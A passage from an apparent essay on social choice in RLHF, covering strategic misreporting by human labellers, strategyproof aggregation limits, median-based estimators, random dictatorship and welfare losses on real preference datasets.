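Either way, the provider has chosen a rule for settling disagreements. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on comparisons often amounts to a Borda count, even when the designers meant to stay neutral. If every pair of responses comes up equally often, the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons gets the highest reward, and it also has the most Borda points. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. That seems right, since a developer who ignores the theory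 still ends up with a voting rule. But Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this line of work assumes people answer honestly.

### What one labeller can do

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each of k labellers compares a fixed set of response pairs. Every response has known features, and a labeller's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. Labellers misreport by answering as someone with different weights would. Because answers are partly random, strategyproofness here means that a labeller can't get a better result on average by misreporting. The provider wants the model with the highest average reward across labellers.

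Suppose Nora cares only about humour and Omar only about detail. Response A scores 1/2 on both features, while B scores 3/4 on humour and 0 on detail. If both answer honestly and the provider adds up their rewards, A wins by 1 to 3/4, and Nora gets 1/2. If she answers as if she disliked detail as much as she likes humour, her apparent reward for A falls to 0. B then wins by 3/4 to 1/2, and she gets 3/4. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to maximise the worst-off labeller's reward.

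One lie can also make a group lose nearly all the value it could have had. Suppose the provider assumes that nobody's rewards exceed 10. Of eleven labellers, ten value A at just under 1 each and B at nothing, while the eleventh values B at 0.01 and A at nothing. B has bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller answers as if he loved bullet points, B can appear to be worth almost 10 to him, slightly more than A is worth to the other ten combined. The provider then picks B, and the group gets 0.01 instead of almost 10.

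Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that adds up individual reward models can do this badly in the worst case, even with only one strategic labeller. But the example takes some bad luck, because the liar can outweigh ten people only if each of them uses about a tenth of the permitted range and B has a feature that nobody cares about.

### Why strategyproof training can lose so much

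A provider could insist on a strategyproof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, however many comparisons people make. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule:

1. Take any election with k voters. Treat the voters as labellers and the options as possible responses to a single prompt. Give each response its own feature, so that a labeller can value each one independently of the rest.
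2. Give each labeller a reward of 1 for their favourite, just under 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the others, in the order they rank them.
3. Run the training method and declare the response it picks the winner. If labellers can't gain by lying, voters can't either.
4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one labeller must then be a dictator, or no more than two responses can ever win.

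Suppose there are ten labellers and the first is a dictator. She ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which is worth 1 to the group, although B would be worth almost 10. If the method can only ever pick one of two responses, the loss can be even larger, because everyone might value both at almost nothing.

Lotteries don't raise the limit. By Gibbard's theorem about lotteries, the only truthful rules are random draws among dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of the ten labellers has a different favourite, which the others value at about 0, and all ten value the same second choice at almost 1. Following a randomly drawn labeller gives the group a total of about 1, while the second choice would give it almost 10. A rule limited to two fixed options could pick the second choice only if it were one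 of the two, and with many possible responses it usually won't be.

If no reward is negative, a random dictatorship with equal odds reaches this limit. Each labeller has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response, which is worth at least as much to them as the group's best response. The expected total reward is therefore at least 1/k of the best possible total. No other strategyproof method has a better worst case, although some may do better in ordinary cases.

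### Using the median labeller

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting the possible outcomes. They assume the provider can set the average level of each feature, such as length or formality, independently of the others. This isn't possible in the voting proof, where making one response more likely makes the others less likely.

With independent dials, the best model turns each one all the way up or all the way down, depending on whether the group's weight for that feature is positive or negative. Choosing a model then becomes a series of yes-or-no questions. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most likely):

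1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their comparisons.
2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, find every median weight that is possible given those margins.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose three labellers give length a weight of +3, −1 and −2. The median is −1, so the provider makes answers short. The first labeller can't change this by claiming +300. If either of the others claimed to like long answers, the provider would make answers long, which neither of them wants. If the provider knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying.

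In practice it has to estimate them, and it might mistake a slight preference for long answers for a slight dislike. A labeller can guard against this by exaggerating. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that labeller i can gain from misreporting is a constant times

κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes and d is the number of features. κᵢ is large if labeller i's comparisons reveal little about some of the models the provider might choose. For example, a labeller who never compares a formal response with an informal one gives the provider no information about which style they prefer. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain.

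The constant can be large because people with very strong preferences nearly always choose the same way, which makes it hard to tell how strong those preferences are. It contains a factor of about 5 if rewards are capped at 1, and about 150 if they are capped at 5.

The second bound concerns the group's loss compared with the best possible average reward. If everyone is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ this loss is at most

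c₁ √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c₂ k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

c₁ and c₂ are constants, and κ* depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model. The same bound applies if labellers use any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign.

The part with n comes from estimation error. Because of the extra factor of k, if the number of labellers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part the same. The other part is meant to cover the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as the number of labellers grows.

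The proof of that first part has a gap. As the group grows, its median approaches its average only if the two are equal in the population the labellers come from, as they are when preferences are symmetric. Suppose 60 per cent of people give answer length a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it +3. The average is +0.6, so the longest answers are best for the group. But with many labellers the median is −1, and the algorithm makes answers as short as possible. If length can range from −1 to +1, the average reward is −0.6 instead of +0.6. More labellers and comparisons would reduce the bound to zero, but the loss would stay at 1.2.

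The drain had the same problem, because the person in the middle opposed it while the average preference was in favour. Honesty is still nearly the best strategy under the algorithm, but without something like symmetry, the algorithm may do no better than a majority vote on each feature.

### Copying a randomly chosen labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues study how a provider should combine people's preferences and mostly leave aside how it estimates them. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features. In their framework, the trained model answers many questions by choosing between two possible responses to each, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

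They describe a model by its impact, which is the average change in each feature compared with tossing a coin on every question. If one response is 2 points longer than the other and the model picks it 75 per cent of the time, that question contributes 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5 to the impact on length. A person's welfare is the sum of these impacts, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Finding the best model for the group therefore means maximising a weighted sum over the possible impacts, which is much easier than searching through a model's internal settings.

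In this framework, pooled RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and copying their choice. This is because fitting the reward model makes its choices match the labellers' choices, on average, for every feature. If there is only one question and 70 per cent of labellers choose the longer response, the trained model gives that response 70 per cent of the time.

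This result assumes that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, and that further training doesn't push the model towards always giving the higher-scoring response. Under Sun and colleagues' training rule, the result would hold for a single question if the starting model gave both responses equally often and λ were 1. With a smaller λ, the larger side would win more often than its share of the labels.

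Suppose labels are noiseless, so people always choose the response they prefer. Each labeller controls a fixed share of the draws on each question and does best by using it for the response they like. The method is strategyproof because it counts how many people prefer each response and ignores how strongly they feel. If each labeller's share is the same on every question, the method is a random dictatorship.

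With noisy labels, people can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Nora is one of ten labellers, and A is worth 1 more to her than B. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If she always chooses A instead, the trained model will pick it 2.7 percentage points more often. If everyone always chooses the option they prefer, the labels become practically noiseless, and the provider learns nothing about how strongly people care.

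It would be hard to accuse Nora of lying, because thinking more carefully before choosing also makes a person more consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't let labellers change individual answers afterwards, partly because allowing it would blur the line between manipulating the result and correcting random mistakes.

Ignoring intensity can leave a group much worse off. Suppose one labeller in 100 would gain 100 from A instead of B, and each of the others would lose 1. A is better for the group by 1, but the model picks it only one time in 100, so the group would do better by tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that whatever odds the designer fixes in advance, some preferences make a random dictatorship's share of the possible gain arbitrarily small, so its worst-case distortion has no limit.

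In this framework, settling each question by majority vote also gives people no reason to lie, as random dictatorship does. The same is true of any other rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely. The provider also doesn't need a separate model for each person, since a single model can reproduce the average effect of a random dictatorship, or come as close to it as one likes.

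### Losses on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to estimate how much a group would lose by using a random dictatorship. The table shows this loss as a share of the best possible gain over coin tosses. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
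|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations (412 Food Rescue) | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The Community Alignment figures come from 2,387 annotators who each made at least 20 comparisons. The food figures come from only 19 people involved in a donation programme, who each made 45 comparisons.

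The losses are smaller where majorities are larger. In the choices about kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which way each feature should count but disagreed about how much. They disagreed more about direction in the other two sets. Still, Wojtowicz and colleagues report that none of the four sets had the pattern behind the unlimited loss, in which a few people care intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes.

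This is weak evidence that the pattern is rare, because these data would probably not show it even if a few people did care far more than the rest. The estimates of intensity come from how consistently each person chose, and the fitting method discourages very large weights. Someone with a thousand times as much at stake as everyone else would therefore look much like someone who was sure of their answers.

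The assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features seems less of a problem. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, and leaving them out there would reduce welfare by about 1 per cent.

Some annotators in Community Alignment were worse off than with coin tosses under pooled RLHF, under random dictatorship, and even under the model that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a provider can prevent this by maximising total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. Average welfare falls as the minimum rises, and most of the drop comes from protecting a small number of people. The minimums don't make people report honestly, however, because the provider still adds up the intensities they report.

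### Why the two papers reach different limits

The two papers seem to disagree about how much welfare a strategyproof method can guarantee, but they study different problems.

| | Limit of 1/k | Pessimistic median | Random labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people report | Any number of comparisons | A limited number of noisy comparisons | Which response they prefer, without noise |
| What the provider chooses | One of many responses to a prompt | The level of each feature, independently | One of two responses to each question |
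| Can a person's welfare be negative? | No | Yes | Yes, compared with a coin toss |
| Gain from lying | None | Shrinks with more comparisons | None |
| Guaranteed share of the best welfare | At most 1/k | None, unless median and average preferences agree | None |

The provider can settle each issue without affecting the others if each question has two responses or each feature has its own setting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters choose one winner from at least three responses, so it doesn't rule out voting on each issue separately.

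Whether a share of 1/k is guaranteed, or no share at all, depends on where the scale starts. In the example with 100 labellers, suppose A is worth 100 to one person and nothing to the rest, while B is worth nothing to that person and 1 to each of the others. A is worth 100 in total and B is worth 99. Drawing a labeller at random gives an average of 99.01, or 99 per cent of the best result. If the scale starts instead at 99.5, the average from a coin toss between A and B, the best result is a gain of 0.50 and the random labeller produces a loss of 0.49. The responses are the same in both calculations, and so is the shortfall of 0.99.

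### Paying labellers for good answers

A provider could also pay labellers for the quality of their answers, for example with a bonus for agreeing with other labellers or with an expert. This gives them a reason to answer carefully, but it doesn't charge them for their influence on the model, whereas the pivotal tax would.

Suppose Nora makes 100 comparisons and earns 10 cents each time she agrees with another labeller. She cares how the model answers political questions, which come up in five of the comparisons. Lying on those five costs her at most 50 cents. If influencing the model is worth more than that to her, she can lie about politics and answer the other 95 questions carefully.

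A bonus for agreement can also make people dishonest when they have no stake in the model. If Nora prefers B but thinks 80 per cent of labellers will choose A, she expects to earn 8 cents on average by choosing A and only 2 by choosing B. More elaborate payments, sometimes called truth serums, correct for this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. They can make honesty the best way to earn money, but someone who cares about the model may still answer dishonestly to influence it, even if they earn less.

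The provider could raise the payments until no lie was worth its cost, as with the bets that Fay and Gus placed on each other's reports. But it would have to know how much the labeller with the most at stake could gain by lying. Neeman's objection to those bets also applies here, because two labellers may expect the same answers from everyone else and still want different things from the model.

Paying for accuracy works better when a question has a right answer, such as whether a piece of code runs. There is no right answer about how formal a model should be, so a bonus for matching an expert would reward labellers for guessing the expert's taste.

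Hao and Duan's method rewards accurate labellers with influence instead of money. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, it identifies the most accurate labellers over time and adjusts each labeller's weight accordingly. But the method assumes that labellers want to influence the estimated rewards, whereas people with a stake in the model care about what it does after training.

It is unclear how often labellers behave strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport to promote views they favour, but give no example from a deployed system. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their four datasets as honest. One person also has little to gain from misreporting in a large group. Among 2,387 labellers, Nora's exaggeration would change the model's choice only about once in 9,000 questions.

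An organised group could gain more by getting its members hired as labellers, since each one would increase the group's share of the draws. Even if everyone answers honestly, pooled RLHF gives people influence according to how many labels they provide, and people who provide none have no influence.
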